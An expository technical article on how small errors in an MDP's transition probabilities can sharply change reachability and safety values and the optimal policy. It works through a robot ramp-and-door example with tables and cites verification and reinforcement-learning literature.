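# Sensitivity of Reachability Goals in Markov Decision Processes to Errors in the Model

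## Reachability goals, Markov decision processes and model error

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting under uncertainty. The agent picks an action, and the next state is then drawn at random according to fixed probabilities. Under a reachability goal, the agent tries to reach a target state eventually, with no deadline, and a way of acting is scored by its probability of success. Such goals are common in the verification of communication protocols, in robot planning and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Verification and planning tools usually take the probabilities as given. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this suits a formally defined protocol better than a real-world system whose dynamics one can at best approximate.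 Anyone who works from an approximation chooses a way of acting in one MDP and uses it in another, so they need to know how well it performs there.

### States, actions and policies

An MDP has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state, and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. For each state s and each action a available in s, these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′. Brázdil and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid. The states are the robot's positions, and the action "move east" normally takes it one cell east, but with some probability a navigation fault puts it one cell north instead.

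An even smaller robot problem illustrates most of the theory. It has three states: start, target and trap. Once the robot enters the target or the trap, it stays there. In the start state, it has two actions.

| Action | Probability of target | Probability of trap | Probability of staying at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ramp | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| door | u | v | 1 − u − v |

The robot gets only one attempt at the ramp. The door is stiff, and each push gets the robot through with probability u, tips it into the trap with probability v, and otherwise leaves it where it was, free to try again. Either probability may be zero. In general, a trap is any state from which the agent cannot reach the target, whatever it does.

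A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, such as two failed pushes at the door, a third that succeeds, and then staying at the target forever. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action, possibly at random, based on the run so far. "Try the door ten times, then take the ramp" is a policy. A policy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. The robot has only two memoryless deterministic policies, which are to always take the ramp or always try the door.

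Fixing a memoryless policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a system that moves between states by chance alone. Under "always door", each step from the start leads to the target with probability u, to the trap with probability v, and back to the start otherwise. The probability of a finite sequence of steps is the product of the individual step probabilities, so two failed pushes followed by a success have probability (1 − u − v)² · u. These products also determine the probabilities of events that concern whole infinite runs, such as eventually reaching the target.

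It often matters which transitions are possible, regardless of how likely they are. The support of an MDP is the set of transitions with probability above zero. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) distinguish the graph structure of the MDP from its precise probabilities in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*. If u = 0.02 and v = 0, the door has two transitions in the support, one to the target and one back to the start. The smallest probability above zero in the MDP is called p_min. If u = 0.02 and v = 0.01, p_min is 0.01.

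An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available in them, such that none of those actions can lead out of the set and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. The agent can therefore stay inside for ever. The target is an end component by itself, and so is the trap. The start is one only when u = v = 0, because pushing at the door then never has any effect. Whether a set is an end component depends only on the support. Under any policy, a run eventually settles in an end component with probability 1, as Brázdil and colleagues recall. So if u or v is above zero, the robot ends up in the target or the trap with probability 1, whichever policy it follows.

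### Reachability, safety and value

A run meets the reachability goal if it ever visits a target state. A version with a deadline requires a visit within k steps. As k grows, the probability of a visit within k steps converges to the probability of meeting the goal without a deadline. Under "always door" with u = 0.02 and v = 0, the robot reaches the target within one step with probability 0.02, within a hundred steps with probability about 0.87, and eventually with probability 1.

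A safety goal requires that the run never visit a bad state. The probability of safety is therefore 1 minus the probability of reaching a bad state, and the safest policy minimises the latter. A policy can be as safe as possible and still fail to reach the target. When u = v = 0, a robot that pushes at the door for ever is certain to avoid the trap, but it never reaches the target.

The value of a policy is the probability that it meets the goal. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the highest probability that any policy achieves from s. Brázdil and colleagues cite the classical result that, for a reachability goal in a finite MDP, some memoryless deterministic policy always attains this maximum, so only finitely many policies need to be compared. For the robot, V(start) is the larger of 0.9, the value of taking the ramp, and the value of "always door", which depends only on u and v.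 Ten pushes followed by the ramp cannot do better than the larger of these, because a failed push leaves the robot where it was, and whatever was best before the push is still best after it.

A nearly optimal policy is often good enough. A policy is epsilon-optimal if its value is within epsilon of the best achievable value in the true MDP. If the best achievable value were 0.93, always taking the ramp would be 0.05-optimal but not 0.01-optimal.

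### The value equations

The values of the states satisfy a system of equations, one for each state:

V(s) = 1, if s is a target state;

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), otherwise, where the sum runs over all next states s′.

The second line averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the best average. Writing x for the unknown value of the start and y for that of the trap, the robot's equations are

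y = y,

x = max(0.9 + 0.1y, u + v·y + (1 − u − v)·x).

The first equation, y = y, holds for any number, because a robot in the trap stays there. Whenever an MDP contains a trap, its equations leave some values undetermined in this way. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) stress in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that the equations have several solutions in general, and that assigning 1 to every state is always one of them. The true values are the smallest solution, which correctly assigns 0 to the trap.

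The same rule settles the less obvious case u = v = 0, in which the door never does anything. With y = 0 the second equation becomes x = max(0.9, x), and every number from 0.9 to 1 satisfies it. The smallest, 0.9, is what the robot can achieve by taking the ramp. A larger solution such as 0.97 is circular, because the start is worth 0.97 only if staying at the start is already worth 0.97.

End components produce these extra solutions. If an MDP's only end components are the target and a single sink state, with their values set to 1 and 0, the equations have exactly one solution. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes a standard way to bring any MDP into this form. The method merges the end components that the agent can never leave, other than the target, into the sink, and shrinks each of the remaining ones to a single state. When u = v = 0, shrinking the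 start removes the useless door and keeps the ramp, leaving x = 0.9 as the only solution.

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) lists several methods for computing the values: linear programming, policy iteration (which builds a sequence of policies until it reaches an optimal one) and value iteration, the usual choice in verification tools. Value iteration starts with 1 for the target states and 0 for all others, and repeatedly substitutes the current numbers into the right-hand side of the equations. After k rounds each number is the highest probability of reaching the target within k steps, so the numbers approach the true values from below. Brázdil and colleagues report that, until about a decade before they wrote, popular tools had no sound stopping rule and could stop far from the right answer. A sound method runs a second iteration downwards from 1 and stops when the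 two are close, but this works only after one has dealt with the end components. Otherwise, with u = v = 0, the upper number for the start would stay at 1.

Choosing an action that attains the maximum in every state does not guarantee an optimal policy. In that same case, the ramp gives 0.9, and so does the door, since it returns the robot to a state worth 0.9. Both actions attain the maximum, yet "always door" has value 0. An optimal policy has to choose maximising actions that also make progress towards the target. The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues, which let a simple program check a computed answer, reflect this. A list of numbers is an upper bound on the values if substituting it once into the right-hand side raises none of them. Checking that the substitution lowers none of them does not prove a lower bound, because the list of all ones passes that check. A certificate for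 a lower bound must also show that every state with a positive claimed value has a finite distance to the target along actions whose expected next value is at least the claimed value. For safety goals, the probabilities are the largest solution of their equations, so one substitution is enough to prove a lower bound but not an upper bound.

### Why reachability is the core of richer goals

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for goals about infinite runs. Its formulas combine facts about a state, such as "the robot is at the charger", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds the language on "next" and "until", and "eventually" and "always" can be defined from them. "Eventually target" is a reachability goal, and "always not trap" is a safety goal. "Always eventually charger" requires a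 robot, such as one on patrol, to return to the charger infinitely often.

Maximising the probability of any such goal reduces to a reachability problem in three steps. The first step translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads which facts hold in each state of the run and tracks progress on the task. Pairing the states of the MDP with those of the automaton gives a larger MDP, the product, whose current state contains all the relevant history. The automaton must not have to guess the future in a way that loses probability, and deterministic automata are always safe, as *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) notes. The second step finds the product states from which the agent can meet the goal with certainty. These include the accepting end components, where the agent can remain for ever while visiting the states that the automaton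 requires. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2011) has the robot cycle through all the permitted actions once it is inside one. The third step maximises the probability of reaching the states found in the second, and this maximum equals the best probability of satisfying the formula. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, add that the second step depends only on the support, so fast graph algorithms can carry it out. Only the third step uses the exact probabilities.

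### Model error

Suppose now that the planner has a model whose states, actions and initial state are right but whose probabilities may be off. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call two such MDPs delta-close if

|P(s, a, s′) − P′(s, a, s′)| ≤ delta

for every state s, action a and next state s′. The model error is the smallest delta for which this holds, that is, the largest difference in any single transition probability.

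Suppose the true door has u = 0.02 and v = 0.01, so that a push leaves the robot at the start with probability 0.97. One planner's model has u = 0.03 and v = 0.02, which gives 0.95 for staying put. The largest difference from the true probabilities is 0.02, and this is the model error. Another planner's model has the correct u but v = 0, which gives 0.98 for staying put and a model error of only 0.01. The second model has the smaller error, but it omits the possible transition into the trap. The first model's error is support-preserving, which means that it changes probabilities without adding or removing possible transitions. A model can also add a transition that does not exist, as a model with v = 0.01 would if the true door could never tip the robot into the trap.

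A model can easily drop a transition. Estimating probabilities by counting outcomes gives probability zero to anything that has not yet occurred, and a hundred pushes at a door with v = 0.01 will include no fall into the trap about 37% of the time. A designer can also overlook a way for an action to fail. Added transitions tend to come from caution, as when an engineer assigns a small failure probability to every action. Dropping a transition changes its probability by at least p_min, so a model with an error below the true p_min contains every possible transition. It may still contain impossible ones, because an added transition can have an arbitrarily small probability.

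## Why a small error can change the probability of reaching the target

### The value of always choosing the door

A robot that always pushes at the door reaches the target on push k + 1 if the first k pushes leave it at the start and the next one gets it through. This has probability (1 − u − v)^k · u. Adding these probabilities over all k gives a geometric series, and if u + v is above zero the sum is

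value of "always door" = u / (u + v).

If u and v are both zero, every term of the series is zero, so the value is zero. Otherwise, only the first push that moves the robot matters, and it sends the robot to the target with probability u/(u + v).

The value depends only on the ratio of u to v. A door with u = 0.02 and v = 0.01 has value 2/3, and so does a door with u = 0.000002 and v = 0.000001. The second door takes 10,000 times as many pushes on average, but the delay does not affect the value because the goal has no deadline. If v = c·u, the value is 1/(1 + c) for every positive u. As u and v shrink towards zero, the value can therefore approach any number from 0 to 1, depending on their ratio. It has no limit at u = v = 0, so no value assigned at that point would make it continuous there.

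The two planners' models of the door with u = 0.02 and v = 0.01 show that a model error can have less effect on the value when it leaves v above zero. The correct value is 0.667. The model with u = 0.03 and v = 0.02 gives 0.6, while the model with the correct u but v = 0 gives 1. The second model's parameters have half the total error of the first's, but its error in the value is five times as large.

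Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, compares two Markov chains with states s0 and s1. In the first chain, both states return to themselves with probability 1. In the second, s0 moves to s1 with probability ε and otherwise stays put, while s1 still returns to itself. The goal is to visit s1 infinitely often, which here amounts to reaching it once, because no run leaves s1. From s0, the value is 0 in the first chain and 1 in the second for every ε above zero, so a model error of only ε changes the value by 1. This is the door with u = ε and v = 0. The paper is mainly about games in which two players choose their moves at the same time, and it proves that the values of such games vary continuously as long as the support stays the same. The two-state example shows that this result fails without that condition, even when there are no choices.

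### The same fact in the equations

With the trap's value set to 0, the value equation for "always door" is x = u + (1 − u − v)·x, which simplifies to

(u + v)·x = u.

The equation x = u + (1 − u − v)·x has only one solution, u/(u + v), when u + v is above zero. If u = v = 0, the equation becomes x = x, which every number solves, and the value is the smallest solution, 0. The slightest change in u or v makes the solution unique again, but it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. On a graph, the solution is the point where the line y = u + (1 − u − v)·x crosses the diagonal. When u + v is small, the line is almost parallel to the diagonal, so a slight shift of the line moves the crossing point a long way.

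The same thing happens in larger chains. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) studies models whose transition probabilities are polynomials in unknown parameters. Once every state that cannot reach the target is given value 0, the equations for the other states have a unique solution. While the support stays the same, so does the set of zero-valued states, and each remaining value is a ratio of two polynomials in the parameters. When a transition vanishes, the set of zero-valued states can grow but never shrink, because removing a transition cannot create a path to the target. For "always door", the start joins this set when u reaches 0. If v is positive, the start's value falls smoothly to 0 as u does, but if v is 0, that value stays at 1 until u reaches 0 and then drops to 0.

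### Goals with an end

A goal with a deadline does not have this problem. Stating a bound requires a distance between the true MDP and the model. For one state and one action, the total variation distance between the true and modelled next-state probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of next states. Let d be the largest of these distances over all states and actions. Then d is at least the model error delta and at most delta times half the number of states.

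Now run the same policy in the true MDP and in the model, side by side. Two distributions at distance d have an overlap of 1 − d, where the overlap is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. One can therefore draw the two next states jointly so that each has its correct distribution and the two coincide with probability 1 − d. While the two runs have coincided so far, the policy can make the same choice in both. The runs then coincide for the first H steps with probability at least (1 − d)^H, and if they do, either both reach the target within H steps or neither does. It follows that

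difference in the probability of reaching the target within H steps ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^H ≤ H·d.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same overlap to track how model errors build up over time.

A discounted goal has no fixed deadline, but it gives less credit for a late success. A run that first visits the target at step t scores gamma^t, where the discount factor gamma lies between 0 and 1. Let W(s) be the expected score of a fixed memoryless policy from state s in the true MDP, and W′(s) its expected score in the model. Both equal 1 at the target. At any other state, W(s) = gamma · Σ P(s, s′)·W(s′), where P(s, s′) is the transition probability under the policy, and the same holds for W′ with the model's probabilities P′. Subtracting the two equations gives

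W(s) − W′(s) = gamma · Σ [P(s, s′) − P′(s, s′)]·W(s′) + gamma · Σ P′(s, s′)·[W(s′) − W′(s′)].

The first sum is at most d in size, because W lies between 0 and 1. The second is at most D, the largest difference between W and W′ over all states. So D ≤ gamma·d + gamma·D, and therefore

D ≤ d · gamma/(1 − gamma).

This bound is the simulation lemma for a reachability goal. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in work on how a learning agent should explore, and reinforcement learning researchers have relied on it since. The version that Lobel and Parr quote allows rewards of up to 1 at every step, and it has (1 − gamma)² in the denominator because the total reward can be as large as 1/(1 − gamma). A reachability goal gives a reward only once, so the score never exceeds 1 and one factor of (1 − gamma) disappears. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) keeps the largest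 possible value as a separate factor, and setting that factor to 1 gives the bound above.

The lemma compares one policy in two MDPs, but it also limits how much a planner loses by optimising in the model, as Lobel and Parr show. The policy that is optimal in the true MDP scores at most D less in the model. The planner's policy scores at least as well in the model as that policy does, and at most D less in the true MDP than in the model. The planner therefore loses at most 2D. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, describe this as a key property for learning near-optimal policies efficiently: for any tolerance, some accuracy of the model is good enough. They point out that goals in linear temporal logic lack this property.

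### What happens as the horizon grows

Both bounds weaken as the agent looks further ahead. Suppose the true door does nothing, so u = v = 0, but the model has u = 0.001 and v = 0. Then d = 0.001. The true probability of reaching the target through the door is 0 for every deadline H, so the difference is the model's probability, 1 − 0.999^H. With discounting, the difference is d·gamma/(1 − gamma + d·gamma). An agent with discount factor gamma looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − gamma) steps, so each row of the table pairs a deadline with the corresponding discount factor.

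| Deadline H | Difference with deadline | Bound H·d | gamma | Difference with discounting | Bound d·gamma/(1 − gamma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 10 | 0.9999 | 0.909 | 9.999 |

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bounds in the last row, which are 1 or more, carry no information. A better proof could lower them below 1, but not far below, because the actual differences also approach 1.

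Lobel and Parr object that the usual simulation lemma becomes vacuous at the large discount factors common in practice. Its proof adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. Their own bound avoids this double counting, and they prove that no bound in terms of the same quantities can be tighter. When the rewards are exact, their bound, as a fraction of the largest possible value, is d·gamma/(1 − gamma + d·gamma), the same expression as for the door. For any fixed d above zero, even this bound tends to 1 as gamma tends to 1. Chatterjee similarly remarks that the known bounds for discounted goals in games depend on the discount factor and become trivial in the limit.

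When the target must be reached by a fixed deadline, the difference between the probability of reaching it in the model and in the true process goes to zero as the model improves. But for any fixed model error, however small, that difference can come arbitrarily close to 1 as the deadline grows later. A reachability goal has no deadline, which amounts to letting the deadline go to infinity before the model error goes to zero, so the difference may not vanish as the model improves.

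In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) trace the difference between the two kinds of goal to how they score a single run. Discounted and finite-horizon goals "effectively terminate", meaning that for any tolerance there is a number H such that two runs with the same first H steps get scores within that tolerance of each other. No such H exists for reachability, since a robot that has failed a million times may succeed on the next push. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) gives an example with a state that the agent leaves for the target with probability 1/2 at each step. The run that stays in this state forever scores 0, but for any n, another run matches its first n steps and then reaches the target, scoring 1.

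Some models tolerate small errors even with a goal of this kind. In the example just given, the value is 1, and a small error barely changes it because the run that stays for ever has probability 0. But when u = v = 0, a robot that always pushes at the door stays for ever with probability 1, so a tiny error in the model can change the score of everything the robot does.

### Small errors can raise the value abruptly but not lower it

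For a fixed policy, let p_H be the probability of reaching the target within H steps. Only finitely many paths have H steps, and each contributes a product of transition probabilities, so p_H is a polynomial in these probabilities and therefore continuous. The policy's value, which is its probability of reaching the target without a deadline, is the supremum of p_H over all H. A supremum of continuous functions need not be continuous, but it is always lower semicontinuous. So if a sequence of models converges to the true MDP, the policy's values in those models cannot converge to anything below its true value.

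The bound for deadlines gives a direct proof. Let V be the true value and ε any tolerance. Choose H so large that p_H in the true MDP is above V − ε/2. In any model with H·d ≤ ε/2, the probability of reaching the target within H steps is at most ε/2 lower than in the true MDP. The value in the model is at least as high as this probability, so it is above V − ε. The argument does not limit how far the value in the model can exceed V, because runs that have missed the target for H steps may never reach it in the true MDP and still reach it later in the model.

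The same conclusion follows from the value equations, whose coefficients converge as the models converge. Any limit of the models' values must therefore solve the equations of the true MDP. The true values are the smallest solution of those equations, so the limit is at least as large. At u = v = 0, the door's equation is x = x, which every number solves, so the value can jump from 0 to any number up to 1.

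*On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) states the result for parametric models and extends it to the highest and lowest values over all policies. The highest value cannot be much lower in a model close enough to the true MDP, because a policy that is optimal in the true MDP does almost as well there. The paper also shows that the value is continuous everywhere in models without cycles. Every run in such a model ends after a limited number of steps, so the value is itself a polynomial. "Always ramp" is of this kind if one ignores the loops at the target and the trap and keeps those two states fixed. The door has a cycle from the start back to itself.

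Whether the value jumps up or down depends on which of the two MDPs one holds fixed. Suppose that the model has u = 0.000001 and v = 0, while the true door does nothing. The model gives a value of 1, and the true value is 0. Starting from the true MDP, the value jumps up, as lower semicontinuity permits. Starting from the model, the value falls from 1 to 0 with an error of only one millionth. This fall is also consistent with lower semicontinuity, which guarantees only that the value stays close to 1 within some distance of the model and does not determine how large that distance is. To guarantee a value of at least 0.95 here, the errors in u and v would have to stay below 0.00000005. A planner who knows only that the model error is at most one millionth cannot rule out a true value of 0.

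Small errors can also affect comparisons between states. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies a measure of how differently two states of a Markov chain behave. This distance is the smallest probability, over all ways of running the chain from both states jointly, that the two runs ever show different labels at the same moment. It is thus a reachability value in a larger model. It is also lower semicontinuous, as the same researchers showed in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025), so under a tiny change to the model it can jump up but not down. When the distance is small, a verification tool can compute a probability for one state and reuse it for the other. In one of their examples, two states are at distance 0.05, so for any goal in a certain logic, including "eventually reach an orange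 state", the results for the two states differ by at most 0.05. An arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities raises the distance to 1, and the two probabilities of reaching orange then differ by more than 0.1. Another pair in the same chain also starts at distance 0.05, but its distance grows only in proportion to the change, so the distance alone is not enough to identify the fragile pair.

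For safety goals the direction is reversed, because a safety probability is 1 minus a reachability probability. It is therefore upper semicontinuous, so tiny errors can lower it abruptly but cannot raise it abruptly. A robot that pushes at the door for ever is perfectly safe when u = v = 0, but is certain to fall into the trap eventually when u = 0 and v = 0.000001. Littman and colleagues use a similar example, in which an action keeps the agent in a good state with probability p and otherwise leads to a bad one. If the agent repeats the action for ever, the probability of always staying in the good state is 1 when p = 1 and 0 for every smaller p. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses the same finite-horizon approximation for systems with continuous states. There the safety probability is upper semicontinuous in the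 system's starting point, but this result does not address errors in the model.

### Which chains have a jump

For "always door", the value jumps only at u = v = 0, provided that the trap remains a trap. If the model may contain any new transition, jumps are far more common. Suppose a Markov chain has value V below 1. We can change it by adding a transition to the target with a small probability η from every other state, and multiplying the existing probabilities by 1 − η so that they still sum to 1. No transition probability changes by more than η. In the new chain, each step from a non-target state leads to the target with probability at least η, so the chance of missing it for k steps is at most (1 − η)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. The new chain therefore has value 1 however small η is, so the value is discontinuous at the original chain, with a jump of 1 − V.

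A small error can change even the ramp's value. If the robot had a one-in-a-billion chance at each step of climbing out of the trap and reaching the target, the ramp's value would be 1 instead of 0.9. In an MDP, adding the new transition to every action has the same effect.

The result is alarming only if such transitions are plausible. If we know that a robot at the bottom of a stairwell cannot get out, we can exclude the added escape route, and small changes in the ramp's probabilities then change its value only slightly. A bound on the model error cannot replace this kind of knowledge. Even if every probability is correct to nine decimal places, an escape transition could still have probability one in ten billion, and the value under a reachability goal is 1 with that transition and 0.9 without it.

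The value is continuous at chains where it equals 1, even if errors can add new transitions, because a small error cannot lower the value abruptly and no error can raise it above 1. Suppose a door has u = 0.02 and v = 0, and an error adds a fall into the trap with probability η. The value becomes 0.02/(0.02 + η), which is 0.995 for η = 0.0001 and approaches 1 as η shrinks. A small error can still cause a large loss if u is also small. If u is 0.0001, the same error halves the value, because the robot now needs thousands of pushes to get through and each one carries the added risk.

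## How the optimal policy changes when the model is slightly wrong

The error in a model's optimal value does not determine how well the model's optimal policy performs. Suppose the robot has no ramp and the true door never moves. A model with u = 0.0001 and v = 0 predicts certain success when success is impossible, but the resulting policy is still optimal because the robot can do nothing except push at the door. Now suppose there is a ramp that never fails and the true door has u = v = 0, while the model gives the ramp a tiny failure probability η and the door u = η and v = 0. The best value is 1 in both the true MDP and the model. The robot achieves it in the true MDP by taking the ramp, but in the model it can do so only by pushing at the door for as long as it takes. A planner using this model therefore predicts the best value exactly but chooses a policy that never reaches the target.

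Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel (2020), in *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control*, study two separate questions about minimising a long-run average cost. They ask whether the optimal cost in a sequence of improving models converges to the true optimal cost, and whether the policies designed for those models approach that cost when they run in the true system. In their simplest counterexample, the true state stays at 0, while the n-th model moves it by 1/n at every step. The cost of a step is the distance from 0, capped at 1. The true average cost is 0, but in every model it is 1, because the state eventually drifts past 1 and never comes back. The same kind of model convergence is enough for discounted costs, since errors in the distant future have little effect on the total. For average costs, Kara and colleagues need further conditions,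 such as uniform ergodicity, under which the effect of the starting state must fade at a common rate. A robot that can end up in either a target or a trap does not meet this condition.

### The definition of a robust goal

The planner cares about what its policy achieves in the true MDP. Alur and colleagues, following Littman and colleagues, call a goal (in their terms, a specification) robust if the following holds for every MDP M and every epsilon > 0. There is a delta > 0 such that

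every policy that is optimal in some MDP delta-close to M is epsilon-optimal in M.

Here M is the true MDP and the delta-close one is the model. The definition requires the planner's policy to be only nearly optimal in M. This must hold for every policy that is optimal in the model, because a planner may return any of them. Delta may depend on M as well as on epsilon, and this matters a great deal.

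Discounted goals are robust by the simulation lemma. Alur and colleagues show that safety goals and goals of maximising the long-run average reward per step are not robust. Svoboda and colleagues state that reachability goals are not robust either, and give this as the reason PAC guarantees are impossible for them.

### Staying in a good state for ever

In Littman and colleagues' example, the agent chooses between two versions of the action described earlier. Action a1 keeps it in the good state with probability p1, and a2 does so with probability p2. Otherwise the agent ends up in a bad state. The goal is to stay in the good state forever. If only one of the two probabilities equals 1, repeating that action succeeds with probability 1 and repeating the other fails with probability 1. If both probabilities equal 1, every policy succeeds, and if both are below 1, every policy fails.

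Suppose the true values are p1 = 1 and p2 = 0.9999. A model with p1 = 0.9999 and p2 = 1 has an error of 0.0001, and a planner who trusts it repeats a2 forever and scores 0 instead of 1. Any model with a smaller error has p2 below 1, so it cannot produce this particular mistake. But p1 may also be slightly below 1 in such a model. Every policy then has value 0 in the model and is therefore optimal in it, so the planner has no reason to prefer a1. With errors this small, the planner fails only when policies tie in the model and it picks a bad one.

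Alur and colleagues change the second action to remove the tie. Their a1 works as before, but a2 is certain to violate the goal when p2 = 1 and has some chance of satisfying it when p2 < 1. For example, a2 could lead to a bad state with probability p2 and otherwise to a state that stays good forever. In the true MDP, p1 = p2 = 1, so repeating a1 succeeds with probability 1. In the model, p1 = p2 = 1 − delta, so repeating a1 fails with probability 1, while a2 succeeds with probability delta. Every optimal policy in the model therefore chooses a2 immediately, and in the true MDP such a policy succeeds with probability 0. This happens for every delta above zero, however small. The planner does get a warning, because the policy's success probability in the model is only delta, but no other policy does better there.

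*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) compares two MDPs with actions a1 and a2. In one, a1 is perfectly safe and a2 fails with a small probability η each time it is taken, and in the other the roles are swapped. No policy is nearly optimal in both. While the agent remains in the good state, it observes nothing that tells the two MDPs apart, so a policy amounts to an infinite sequence of actions, possibly a random one. Any such sequence contains at least one of the actions infinitely often, and therefore fails with probability 1 in the MDP where that action is unsafe. The policy's values in the two MDPs can therefore add up to at most 1. Choosing one action by a fair coin toss and repeating it forever achieves 1/2 in each.

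With discounting, the choice of action hardly matters. The discounted goal gives a run a score of 1 − λ^k if it leaves the good state after k steps, and 1 if it never leaves. With λ = 0.99 and η = 0.0001, repeating the wrong action forever scores about 0.990 on average.

### Three errors of the same size

Suppose the model of the robot with the ramp and door describes the ramp, the trap and the target correctly, and only the door's probabilities are wrong. Each of the following models has a model error of exactly 0.0001.

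**An invented transition.** The true door never opens (u = v = 0), but the model has u = 0.0001 and v = 0. In the model, the door eventually opens with probability 1, after 10,000 pushes on average, so "always door" has value 1 and the planner chooses it over the ramp. The real robot pushes forever and never succeeds, whereas the ramp would have succeeded with probability 0.9.

The problem arises partly from requiring a policy that is exactly optimal in the model. The policy "push 100,000 times, then take the ramp" is less than 0.00001 short of optimal in the model, and it achieves 0.9, the best possible value, in the true MDP. However, limiting the number of pushes does not protect the robot against every error of this size. If the true door had u = 0 and v = 0.0001, the model error would still be 0.0001, but 100,000 pushes would almost certainly put the robot in the trap.

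**A missed transition.** Now the true door has u = 0.0001 and v = 0, but the model has u = v = 0. The door is useless in the model, so the planner chooses the ramp. The ramp succeeds with probability 0.9, as predicted, but the door would have succeeded with certainty. Experience will not correct the mistake, because the prediction for the ramp is accurate and the robot never tries the door.

The invented and the missed transition involve the same two MDPs, with the true MDP and the model swapped. If the ramp succeeds with probability r, the invented transition lowers the probability of reaching the goal by r, and the missed one lowers it by 1 − r. Missing the transition would be the worse error if r were below 1/2.

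**A near tie.** The door has u = 0.001 in both the true MDP and the model, but v is 0.0002 in the true MDP and 0.0001 in the model. The value of "always door" is therefore 0.833 in the true MDP and 0.909 in the model. The ramp's value of 0.9 lies between the two, so the planner picks the door when the ramp is better, which reduces the true value by 0.067.

| Error | True u, v | Model u, v | Choice | Predicted value | Actual value | Best value | Loss |
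|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented transition | 0, 0 | 0.0001, 0 | door | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Missed transition | 0.0001, 0 | 0, 0 | ramp | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Near tie | 0.001, 0.0002 | 0.001, 0.0001 | door | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.9 | 0.067 |

### A change of policy and a loss of value

In all three examples the planner picks the wrong action, but the loss ranges from 0.067 to 0.9. A change of policy does not by itself show that a goal is sensitive to model errors, because the optimal policy also changes abruptly with discounted goals, which are robust. The robot has only two memoryless deterministic policies, so the best one switches abruptly where their values are equal. For u = 0.001, this happens at v = 0.000111.

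The proof that Lobel and Parr give for the planner's loss separates the change of policy from its cost. Let π* be the policy that is optimal in the true MDP and π′ the planner's policy, which is optimal in the model. Write V(π) for the value of a policy in the true MDP and V′(π) for its value in the model. Then

V(π*) − V(π′) = [V(π*) − V′(π*)] − [V′(π′) − V′(π*)] + [V′(π′) − V(π′)].

The left-hand side is the loss. On the right, the first bracket is the amount by which the model underestimates the value of the truly best policy. The second, which is never negative, is the margin by which the planner's policy outperforms the truly best one in the model. The last is the amount by which the model overestimates the value of the planner's policy.

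| Error | Undervaluation of the best policy | Margin in the model | Overvaluation of the planner's policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented transition | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Missed transition | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Near tie | 0 | 0.009 | 0.076 | 0.067 |

The loss cannot exceed the sum of the undervaluation and the overvaluation, so changing policy loses little if the model gets both policies' values nearly right, as in the near tie. In that example, the loss disappears once the error is small enough. With the true door at u = 0.001 and v = 0.0002, the planner still correctly chooses the ramp if any errors in the door's and the ramp's probabilities are below about 0.00008.

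By lower semicontinuity, the undervaluation of π* goes to zero as the model converges to a fixed true MDP, so any loss that remains is due to the model overestimating the probability that the planner's policy reaches the goal. For safety goals, the overvaluation of the planner's policy goes to zero instead, and any remaining loss is due to undervaluing π*. In the safety example of Alur and colleagues, the model undervalues the best policy by 1 and, in the layout described above, overvalues the planner's policy by only delta.

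Palasamudram and colleagues point out that an MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so unless all of them are equally good, there is a positive gap between the best value and the next-best one. If a planner returns one of these policies and its value is known to fall short of the best by less than this gap, the policy is optimal.

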